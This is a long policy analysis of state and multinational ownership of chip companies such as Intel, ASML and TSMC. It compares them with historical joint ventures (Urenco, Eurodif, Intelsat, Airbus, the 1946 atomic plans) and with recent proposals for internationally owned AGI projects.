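As an investment, the government's stake has done very well. It was worth $27.1 billion on 1 December, down from a peak of $61.7 billion on 30 June, with shares in escrow included in both figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Intel released about 24 million of the escrowed shares in the nine months to 26 September. Those shares and the ones issued at closing were together worth about $18.7 billion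 on 1 December.

To get these shares, Washington gave up powers it had under the old grant contract, which required Intel to reach construction or production milestones before it was paid and to share some of the cash from very successful projects. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal shows that the government dropped both requirements. The government kept limits on expansion in certain foreign countries and on the use of grant money for dividends, but these come from the grant contract and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law behind the grants, so they would apply even if the government sold every share.

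The government gave up some control over what Intel built in return for a larger claim on its profits. That may have been good for taxpayers, but it was a strange choice for a government whose stated aim was to increase American chip production.

The US government also had great influence over Intel before it owned any shares in the company. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, reports that board papers in a shareholder's lawsuit describe a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel's finance chief against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board also heard that it should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". Intel says the deal was legal and good for the company. In May, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case.

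Senior US officials helped persuade Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive, although the government owned no part of the company. This also suggests that a government can influence a chip company without owning shares in it. Trump has since said he might want a stake. The government already earns money from Nvidia without being a shareholder, because it takes a cut of the company's licensed sales to China.

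But owning shares may change how a government uses the powers it already has. The Commerce Department issues the export licences that Nvidia and AMD need, and it now profits if they become Intel's customers. OMFIF suggests that the administration might press both companies to manufacture with Intel. CSIS warns of a conflict between the government's roles as investor and regulator. A foreign customer might wonder whether Intel's rivals would get fair treatment. Intel warned that the stake could bring new restrictions abroad, where the company made 76% of its sales in 2024.

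### ASML's customers as shareholders

In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung paid about €3.85 billion for a combined 23% of ASML and separately promised it research money over five years. ASML passed the €3.85 billion on to its other shareholders, so only the research money went toward developing new machines.

| Customer | Stake in ASML | Research money |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €276 million |
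| Samsung | 3% | €276 million |

The shares gave the three companies almost no control. The companies agreed to vote only in exceptional circumstances, and ASML remained free to sell the resulting machines to anyone. SK Hynix and Micron, which paid nothing towards the programme, now use EUV machines too.

Because ASML also sold machines to competitors, a chipmaker that paid for its research would help them as much as itself, so each had a reason to wait for the others to pay. The customers wanted shares because they would then earn something from those sales too. Intel and TSMC would each recover their research money if ASML's total value rose by about €5.5 billion (€829 million ÷ 0.15 and €276 million ÷ 0.05). Samsung paid as much for research as TSMC but had a smaller stake, so it would need a rise of about €9.2 billion.

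The size of a chipmaker's stake in ASML had little to do with who benefited most from its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Intel owned three times as much of ASML as TSMC did, but TSMC was using EUV in volume production by 2019 and Intel only in 2023. TSMC sold its ASML shares in 2015 and kept buying machines like any other customer. Intel and Samsung sold their shares later.

### TSMC's plants in Japan and Germany

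TSMC has partners in two of its foreign subsidiaries. Under a split announced in 2024, it owns about 86.5% of JASM, which runs its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, while Sony has about 6%, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. In Germany it owns 70% of ESMC, which is building a fab in Dresden, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP have 10% each. TSMC operates both plants. The Dresden fab and the first one in Kumamoto are for older processes that suit cars and image sensors, so neither will make the processors for leading AI accelerators.

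TSMC's partners share in the profits and losses and can vote, but TSMC can outvote them on ordinary business. The partners in ESMC, the German venture, together hold 30%, so they could block a change to its charter only if all of them voted against it. In both ventures, the partners' supply of chips depends on the orders they committed to, and TrendForce describes those commitments as a condition for the ventures. Having customers as partners reduces TSMC's risk of an empty fab.

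Japan has promised up to about ¥1.2 trillion for two fabs in Kumamoto, and Germany up to €5 billion for a fab in Dresden. Neither government took shares, but both attached conditions to the money. In Kumamoto, JASM has to keep producing for at least ten years and raise output when chips are scarce. In Dresden, ESMC agreed to give priority to certain European orders in a shortage and to share unexpectedly high profits with the German government. Germany therefore has a limited claim on both profit and output without being a shareholder.

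The table shows which powers each party obtained in the four cases.

| Party | Profit | Votes | Veto | Right to buy output | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wingtech in Nexperia | All of it | All, until October 2025 | Until October 2025 | No separate right | None |
| Dutch government in Nexperia | None | None | Until it suspended the order | None, but could secure supply in an emergency | Yes, in the Netherlands |
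| US government in Intel | Up to 9.9% | Yes, mostly tied to the board | None, but a warrant discourages one kind of sale | Through a military contract | Yes, before it had shares |
| Intel, TSMC and Samsung in ASML | 23% together | Only in exceptional cases | None | None | None |
| TSMC's partners in Japan and Germany | 13.5% and 30% | Yes, as minorities | Joint, over ESMC's charter | Through their orders | None |
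| Japanese and German governments | Germany: part of any unexpected profit | None | None | Domestic or European priority in a shortage | Yes, over the plants |

### When a share adds something

A government that wants chips can usually do better with a supply contract than with shares. Nvidia has reserved years of memory, wafers and packaging through purchase commitments, without owning its main suppliers. In a shortage, a customer with a contract gets its chips before a shareholder without one. A government that wants a fab on its own soil can pay for one, as Japan and Germany did, and write the conditions into the grant. To control exports or stop a foreign takeover, it needs laws, which it can enforce against companies without owning shares in them.

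Shares are more useful when a project will benefit companies that don't pay for it. ASML's customers used shares in ASML to recover some of the value of research that also helped their competitors. Several governments could do the same if they paid for a second supplier of EUV machines, which would benefit chipmakers everywhere. A contract could also promise funders part of the profits, but the parties would have to define which profits came from the research. Shares avoid this problem because their value rises with the value of the whole company.

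Shares can also help with decisions that nobody foresaw. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because no contract can cover every situation, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. For instance, a contract for a tenth of TSMC's 2 nm output might not cover what happens if TSMC converts the fab to A14. A shareholder could influence that choice only with enough votes to control the board or a veto that covers the decision, so a passive 10% stake like the one in Intel would hardly help.

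A board seat also gives access to information. Directors learn about plans, output and delays long before the public does, which would help governments that want to know how many AI chips exist. But directors normally have to keep this information confidential, so the owners would need to agree in advance on what their representatives could report. A government with legal authority over a plant can require reports without a board seat.

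Most countries have no such authority over TSMC or ASML, and they can't create it by passing a law at home. Shares with a veto could give them a say that they could otherwise get only by persuading Taiwan, the Netherlands or the United States. But the host country can suspend an owner's votes, as happened to Wingtech, or stop deliveries, as China did with its export ban. The foreign owners would need the host governments to promise by treaty not to do either, except under agreed conditions. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to govern their joint uranium-enrichment company, Urenco. For a country without authority over the plant, such a promise would probably be worth more than a larger shareholding.

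## Jointly owned strategic industries of the past

Several groups of states have shared an industry they needed. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands govern the uranium company Urenco by treaty. Iran bought a stake in a similar company in France but never got any uranium from it. The United States and its allies jointly owned the first worldwide satellite network, and four European countries built up a joint aircraft maker, Airbus. In 1946 the United States also proposed that an international agency own every plant able to make material for atomic bombs.

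### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and a typical power station needs 3–5%. A bomb needs around 90%, which the same machines can produce, so a country that can enrich its own fuel already has much of what it needs to make a weapon.

In the 1960s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. Their ministers agreed in March 1969 to set up a joint company, with each country building its own pilot plant, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. The three countries signed the treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo a year later.

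The treaty, published by the UK government as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), entitles each country, or a company it nominates, to an equal share. The British and Dutch states each hold a third, and German power companies own the remaining third. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the company and can give it binding orders. The committee decides only by unanimous vote, so each government can veto changes of ownership, the sites of major plants, and any export of technology, equipment or uranium from the three countries.

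The treaty deals with supply separately from the shares. Urenco must do its best to fill every order from customers in the three countries, even if it has to build new capacity. Suppose a German order needs a £100 million expansion, and Urenco and the other two governments will provide only £60 million. Urenco must fill the order if Germany or its power companies provide the other £40 million. In a shortage, this clause would help Germany more than its third of the votes would.

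The partners also agreed not to exploit centrifuges commercially outside the venture. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint company, which has four months to accept. No partner has left in more than fifty years, although any could do so after the first ten with a year's notice. A departing partner would keep its duties on secrecy and nuclear weapons until the partners agreed on replacements for those duties.

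The need for unanimity has sometimes delayed decisions. In the late 1970s, the British and German governments were ready to approve a contract to supply Brazil, but Dutch demands for stricter safeguards held it up.

Secrecy was a bigger failure, although the partners had taken it seriously from the start. The *Interim Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1970), their first accord on secrecy, took effect on the day they signed the main treaty, 16 months before the treaty itself came into force. In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent time at the Almelo plant translating documents on an advanced German centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts, and went on to lead Pakistan's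 enrichment programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The German documents were in Almelo because the partners had pooled their research. Each government could veto an official transfer of technology, but all three relied on the others' contractors to vet their staff carefully.

### Eurodif and Iran

When France organised Eurodif in 1973, it planned instead to build and run one large enrichment plant at Tricastin, in the south of the country, with foreign partners helping to pay for it and buying its output. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method that pushes uranium gas through porous barriers.

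In *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Barzashka quotes the shareholdings in Eurodif from a 1977 report for the US government. France had 28%, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. The other 25% belonged to Sofidif, a holding company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian. This gave Iran an indirect stake of 10% (40% of 25%) and brought France's total to 43%.

Besides Iran's payment for shares, the shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant in 1974, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. The loan was to entitle Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. The new government initially had no interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying.

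Iran then demanded its loan back, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. They settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. American prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so this was worth much less than the $1 billion Iran had lent. By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and wanted the uranium. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

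Iran still had its 10% stake, but its claim to uranium had come from the purchase agreement, which it had cancelled. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) stated that under the 1991 settlement Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif could only take part in Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on dividends. By then France was also withholding Iran's dividends, because the UN Security Council had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Of the five powers that a government might want from a share, Iran had kept two: a claim on profits, which France could suspend, and a small say in the company.

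A valid contract would have given Iran a better case, but Iran still might not have received the uranium. The only plant was in France, under French law, and Iran did not know how to build another. Even a treaty like Urenco's Treaty of Almelo might not have been enough. It provides for arbitration, but any partner can block this by objecting on security grounds, as France probably would have done.

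Shares in foreign plants can secure supply. Eurodif supplied its other partners for decades and exported fuel to almost 100 reactors. But Belgium, Italy and Spain stayed on good terms with France throughout, so nothing tested their rights as severely. Urenco's partners have further protection because each has a working plant on its own soil and access to the technology. If one government stopped deliveries, the other two could keep enriching uranium.

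According to Arms Control Today, Iran has used the Eurodif episode to argue that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and needs to produce its own fuel. Chinese officials draw a similar conclusion from American export controls on chips.

### Intelsat

Urenco's partners were roughly equals, whereas the United States was so far ahead in satellite communications in the early 1960s that it could have gone on alone. It still chose to share ownership through Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization.

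*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, attributes the US choice to make Intelsat jointly owned mainly to the Cold War. President Kennedy wanted a success in space that would impress poorer countries. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellites, but most international calls were between America and Europe, so it had little reason to serve other regions. A global system would also need foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory.

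Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to represent the United States and build a satellite communications system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed the interim agreements that established Intelsat. Each member invested money and paid for the service it used. In return it got a share of the revenue, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to run its own ground stations. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites. Members' companies got contracts in proportion to their countries' investment only if their price and quality were competitive.

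Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. The United States got just over 60%, partly because long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, counted too. Later members could take no more than 17% of the votes between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

That majority was not enough for fourteen kinds of important decision, which needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members could not agree within 60 days on a budget, contract or launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Europe could therefore delay a launch for two months, but it could not stop one that the United States and the other three countries supported. In practice, members made most decisions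 unanimously.

The Europeans accepted these terms because they had no comparable satellites or rockets, and because the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks on permanent agreements began in February 1969. The members settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. They also gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional networks, which the United States had wanted to prohibit.

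By then the United States had most of what it wanted. Intelsat had launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had also persuaded Intelsat to choose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. The United States gave up later influence in return for control over these early decisions.

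Intelsat was still subject to American law despite being jointly owned. Forethought notes that American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes.

Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001 because they no longer needed it, not because of a dispute over votes. Domestic satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination extended those cuts to poor countries, which had few alternatives. After the Cold War, Washington had less interest in paying for goodwill in poor countries.

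### Airbus

Airbus is the best example of joint ownership creating a competitor to an established leader. French and German companies founded it as equal partners in 1970, Spain's CASA joined the next year, and British Aerospace followed in 1979. Their governments lent them money to develop new aircraft, and the companies were to repay it from sales. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded.

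Airbus's partners divided production by country, with Britain making the wings, for example. Each partner owned part of Airbus and also supplied it, so it could gain by charging more for its own parts and had little reason to reveal what they cost to make. In 2001 the partners replaced this arrangement with a single company. Governments that funded a second maker of EUV machines might face the same problem if each insisted on work for its own suppliers.

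### The 1946 plans for atomic energy

After the Second World War, some American officials and scientists proposed international ownership to keep atomic weapons out of national hands, whereas the other ventures existed to supply a commercial product. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, published a detailed plan in March 1946. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its main author.

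*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own all uranium and thorium mines and refineries, along with every reactor or separation plant that could make bomb material. Countries could run research reactors and less dangerous power stations under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority.

The committee preferred ownership to inspection because inspectors would have had to judge what each plant was for. A uranium mine that secretly supplied a bomb programme would look much like one that a country ran for peaceful use. Giving the Authority the sole right to run mines would avoid this problem, because any other mine would break the agreement. Inspectors under current proposals to monitor AI chips would have a harder task, since companies would still own most of the chips and use them for lawful purposes.

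*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended putting similar plants in several countries, so that a government that seized one would gain no lead over the others. The committee did not expect the Authority to be able to defend a plant against its host country. It thought that after a seizure, a government would still need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give other countries time to respond. Jointly owned fabs in several countries could offer similar protection, but only if the remaining fabs could keep running without the country that broke the agreement.

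President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it substantially. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. He also left mining to private industry. His version called for an early survey of Soviet uranium resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only later. The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain.

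The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* describes it as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

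The veto was probably not the main obstacle, though it got much of the attention at the time. If a country had broken the treaty and started building bombs, the others could have acted against it whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find so many causes of failure that better diplomacy alone would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Many American officials valued their country's monopoly and expected it to last many years.

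The order of the steps was harder to settle. Henry Wallace, then the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with information about the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to reveal both before the United States gave up anything comparable. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have had no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret. An inspection system thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets.

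Even a signed agreement might have needed major changes, because two of its technical assumptions were wrong. The committee believed uranium and plutonium could be "denatured" to make them useless for bombs, which is not possible in the way it imagined. It also thought usable uranium was rare, but by the 1950s geologists had found much more. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

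The table compares the five cases.

| | Who owned it | Who decided | Who held the technology | Who got the output | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Britain, the Netherlands and German companies, a third each | Three governments, unanimously | All three partners | Customers in the three countries, and approved export customers | Secrecy, when Khan took centrifuge designs |
| Eurodif | France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Iran | Mainly France, under French law | France | Customers with purchase contracts | Iran's contract, then its relations with France |
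| Intelsat | Member countries, roughly by use | Members by weighted vote, with an American majority at first | Mainly American companies, with access for members | Members and other paying users | Its near-monopoly, as other networks grew |
| Airbus, until 2001 | French, German, British and Spanish companies | The companies, with government funding | Each partner for its own parts | Airlines that bought aircraft | The split between owners' and suppliers' interests |
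| Atomic Development Authority (proposed) | An international agency | The agency, under UN oversight | The agency | Countries, under licence | US–Soviet negotiations, before it existed |

### Where chips differ

When these ventures began, governments controlled much of what the partners needed. The United States had a monopoly on the rockets for Intelsat's satellites, and public programmes had developed much of Urenco's technology. Today private shareholders own most of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, and the companies can pay for their own growth. COMSAT raised $200 million when it first sold shares, or about $2 billion in today's money. TSMC plans to invest at least thirty times that in 2026. Governments can buy shares in these companies at a high price or finance a challenger, as they did with Airbus, but unlike Intelsat, they would be entering a market that already has established companies.

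Chip technology also changes much faster than the technology in these cases. Intelsat's permanent agreements came into force four years after talks began. TSMC went from 3 nm to 2 nm in about three years, and Nvidia releases a new accelerator almost every year. A committee like Urenco's could still approve sites and long-term budgets, because a new process and its fabs take five to seven years, but it would be far too slow to decide which customer gets wafers next month.

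Eurodif's owners had a stake in a plant whose technology was becoming outdated. Gaseous diffusion uses dozens of times as much electricity as centrifuges, and Eurodif, unlike Urenco, did no research on enrichment technology. Its French operator, Areva, eventually bought half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business, and the Eurodif plant closed in 2012. A government with a share in a single 2 nm fab would have the same problem within a few years. To avoid this, it would need a right to take part in the next manufacturing process, or a share in the company that develops it.

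A right to part of the output is also harder to define for chips. Enrichment is a standard service, so it was clear what Iran's 10% entitled it to. A government entitled to a tenth of TSMC's wafers would still need an accelerator design, high-bandwidth memory and packaging before it could use them for AI. A right to finished accelerators, or to time on them in a data centre, might be more useful.

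Theft may be less damaging in chipmaking than it was for Urenco. The designs Khan stole, along with his supplier contacts, helped Pakistan build working centrifuges. Someone who stole the plans for TSMC's 2 nm process would still lack EUV machines and the experience needed for good yields. The partners could therefore share some technical information at less risk, though a competitor that already had the machines could learn a great deal from it.

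The number of suppliers is the hardest difference to deal with. Urenco's partners could develop and make their own centrifuges, but a group that jointly owned TSMC would still depend on suppliers in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, the United States and South Korea. Including Taiwan's, six governments could interrupt production. If each had a veto and independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to any given proposal, all six would agree 53% of the time, compared with 73% for three governments.

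The same dependence gives America's allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964. Forethought expects this to make a joint project more attractive to Washington but also to slow negotiations, since the allies can hold out for better terms. Its later *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat as the model for a draft treaty.

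## Proposals for multinational ownership

The case for several countries owning the AI chip industry together rests on four premises:

1. A few companies make something that nearly every country needs.
2. One or two governments control those companies, so they can coerce other countries, and rivalry over the companies could contribute to a war.
3. Countries that owned the companies together would stop one another from abusing that control.
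4. Governments could arrange this without making the companies much worse at their work.

The first premise is hard to dispute for TSMC and ASML. Export controls support the second premise's claim about coercion, but its claim about war is weaker because chips are not Beijing's main reason for wanting Taiwan. Joint ownership could still give China less to gain from cutting off America's chip supply, but only if China were an owner or had a guaranteed supply, and some proposals exclude China.

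Whether the third premise holds depends on the voting rule. Suppose six governments own a foundry and a country outside the group wants to buy its chips. If every owner has to approve the sale, any of the six can block it, so the outsider may be worse off than it is today. If refusing the sale requires a majority, no single owner can block it. Under either rule, the host governments' export laws would still apply.

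The fourth premise is the least tested, because the technology of Airbus and Urenco changed much more slowly than that of chips.

### What the countries would own

Governments could share ownership of fabs and toolmakers such as TSMC and ASML, of accelerator designers such as Nvidia, of AI data centres, or of the companies that develop AI models. The benefits would depend on which they own. A share in a data centre gives a country computing power until the chips wear out or become outdated, but no say over who gets the next generation of chips. A country that owns part of a fab may have that say, but it would still need computing power from elsewhere to train models.

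Four detailed proposals deal with data centres and AI developers. Forethought's plan, by the philosopher William MacAskill, calls for an international project modelled on Intelsat. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes private AI companies with shareholders all over the world. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership led by the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that middle powers build their own models together.

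The four proposals are useful for thinking about chipmakers because a plan for a jointly owned fab would also have to settle who joins, who votes and what happens when a member leaves. None would have governments buy TSMC, ASML or Nvidia, but three use access to chips as a reward for joining or a penalty for staying out.

| Proposal | What members would share | Who would decide | How a member could leave | Role of chip companies |
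|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | An AI project and its data centres | The United States on most matters | No exit clause in the draft treaty | Suppliers |
| Bostrom | Shares in one or more AI companies | Shareholders and managers, under the host country's laws | By selling its shares | Suppliers, many already open to investors |
| Belfield | A computing cluster and the models trained on it | The United States, after consulting the others | By withdrawing | Partners and suppliers |
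| Abecassis and colleagues | Computing power, data, staff and models | Left to the founders | Not specified | Suppliers, mostly American |

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but includes them so that others can criticise them.

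The project would have nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. MacAskill adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the chip supply chain depends on them, which gives them bargaining power. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", MacAskill's term for those that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would vote.

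Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could together block a major decision, although they would own only a few per cent of the project.

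The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits the founders' vote and asks only for two-thirds of the votes by shareholding. That omission could matter a great deal. If companies bought the whole 23%, and those shares carried no votes, the American share of the remaining votes would be

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%

That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could also make major decisions alone. A treaty could prevent this by restoring the founders' vote or fixing the American share of votes at 52%, regardless of who bought the other shares.

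Members would receive a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips. They would need the project's approval to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train any model. Non-member countries in good standing would get limited access to the project's models, part of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

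Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. To stop the United States from seizing the project, MacAskill would give leaders from every founding country access to a kill switch for the data centres. He does not say in the note how many of them would have to agree to use it. New Zealand alone could halt the project if one were enough, while requiring all nine to agree would let the United States block a shutdown aimed at itself.

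The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to replace it with a permanent one within five years of the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with an interim agreement that favoured the United States, and its other members later negotiated better terms. Members of the proposed treaty could not count on doing the same, because a country that controlled the first AGI might have little need to bargain.

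MacAskill treats chipmakers as suppliers. Governments could promise to buy a very large number of chips, which would give TSMC and Nvidia more confidence to expand, and members would press ASML and TSMC to build more capacity. The United States would get the best chips first, and might get a guarantee that the most advanced ones went only to the project. These terms would help persuade it to join, but they would also strengthen American control over chips that other countries already struggle to get.

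Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill thinks its absence would make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later. The Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines TSMC uses, would share in the founders' veto. Taiwan would not, even though TSMC makes most AI accelerators there. Excluding Taiwan from the founders is one of the weakest parts of the design, because the project would depend on Taiwanese chips from the first day.

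MacAskill does not apply his shares to a fab, but doing so shows what the terms would cost. Suppose the members built a $30 billion module for 2 nm chips, and countries in good standing received their 10% free. The other shareholders, who would hold 90% of the shares, would have to cover the whole cost. The United States would pay $17.3 billion, the other eight founders $5 billion between them, and outside investors $7.7 billion. The United States could then decide by simple majority who got the wafers. If the smaller owners wanted protection in a shortage, the treaty would have to count wafer allocation as a major decision. It is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, which he wrote for an AI project.

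### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom would rely on ordinary company law instead of a new international organisation. People, companies and governments anywhere could buy shares in the firm or firms developing AGI, which the host government, probably the American one, would regulate. Bostrom argues that investors trust property law more than they would trust an untested treaty body, and that governments could adopt the model much faster because AI companies already resemble it.

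Some shares would carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone can buy class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have 10 votes each and class C shares have 1,000. The company could reserve classes B and C for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders. Foreign governments and their citizens could invest up to some high limit, such as 20% for any one country.

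These numbers could separate profit from control almost completely. Suppose a company has 90 class A shares, 9 class B shares and 1 class C share, which carry 90, 90 and 1,000 votes respectively, or 1,180 in all. The owner of the class C share gets 1% of the profit and 85% of the votes. A country that reaches the 20% limit with only class A shares gets 20% of the profit and 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely distributed too, but the share classes don't ensure it.

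The same problem affects Bostrom's argument that the model is fairer than a project owned by the American government. The argument compares Gini coefficients, which are 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Bostrom estimates the coefficient at 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be 0.96 for a project that Americans owned equally and nobody else owned. The comparison is a reasonable guide to how evenly the profits would be shared, but control could be much more unequal because many people's shares might carry few votes.

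Foreign investors would also need assurance that the host government would not seize the company. Bostrom suggests public pledges, laws, treaties and data centres spread across several countries. Another safeguard would let foreign governments shut down the company's American data centres if, for example, two-thirds of them agreed. Under this rule, no country could stop the project by itself, a possibility that MacAskill's kill switch leaves open.

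Bostrom notes that Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, and many other companies in the chip supply chain are already publicly traded. Foreign governments therefore do not need a new scheme to invest in Nvidia or TSMC. Extending the rest of the model to those companies would mainly add protection against seizure, which could have helped Wingtech, the Chinese owner that lost control of Nexperia.

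Owning shares would not secure a country's supply of chips unless an agreement also protected shareholders' countries against export bans. Under Bostrom's basic model, the United States could still restrict chip exports and urge its allies to do the same. It might even offer the right to buy class C shares to countries that joined the restrictions.

Another drawback of the version with a single AI company is that governments would help that company by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and waiving competition law. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. A single AI developer might have more time for safety work because no competitor would be close behind. This argument does not apply to chips, because buyers already have too few alternatives to TSMC and a merger would remove those.

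### Belfield's allied partnership and Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, separates control of chips from ownership of an AI project. His proposed Secure Chips Agreement would control chip exports without anyone buying shares. It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept inspections. Members would sell large numbers of the best AI chips only to countries that a new International AI Agency had found to be following its safety rules.

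The agreement would grow in stages. Members would first give each chip an identity number and record who owned it. Belfield thinks a basic register would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would later check the records at random, and manufacturers would build in features that reveal a chip's location or let an authority switch it off. In the last stage, members would begin to withhold chips from countries that stayed outside the agency.

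This deals with part of the complaint about coercion, because a country without access would know what it had to do to get it, whereas American export rules can change without warning. But the exporting countries would still set the conditions. Belfield concedes that other countries might see an unfair divide like the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and that China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield also estimates that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of chips made on processes below 7 nm, so the agreement could exclude phones and most other electronics.

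Belfield's other proposal is a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would pay for a very large computing cluster and train AI models on it. Possible members include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and EU countries. Companies including Nvidia, ASML and TSMC would take part but would still belong to their shareholders. Belfield expects that nationalising the leading technology companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and that seizing them would meet strong legal and political resistance. The same reasoning applies to chipmakers, which are now also among the world's most valuable companies.

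Belfield models the partnership on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The United States led it, and allies joined in three tiers according to how much they paid. Countries in higher tiers got earlier delivery, more access to the technology and more chances for their companies to win contracts. A fab could similarly set each country's place in the queue for wafers by its contribution. But the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns, which would do more harm in chipmaking, where a two-year delay can leave a product a generation behind.

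The allies would probably have no votes. Belfield considers unanimous decisions, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each could lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. The United States would likely consult its allies and then decide. They could object, or withdraw if they disagreed strongly enough.

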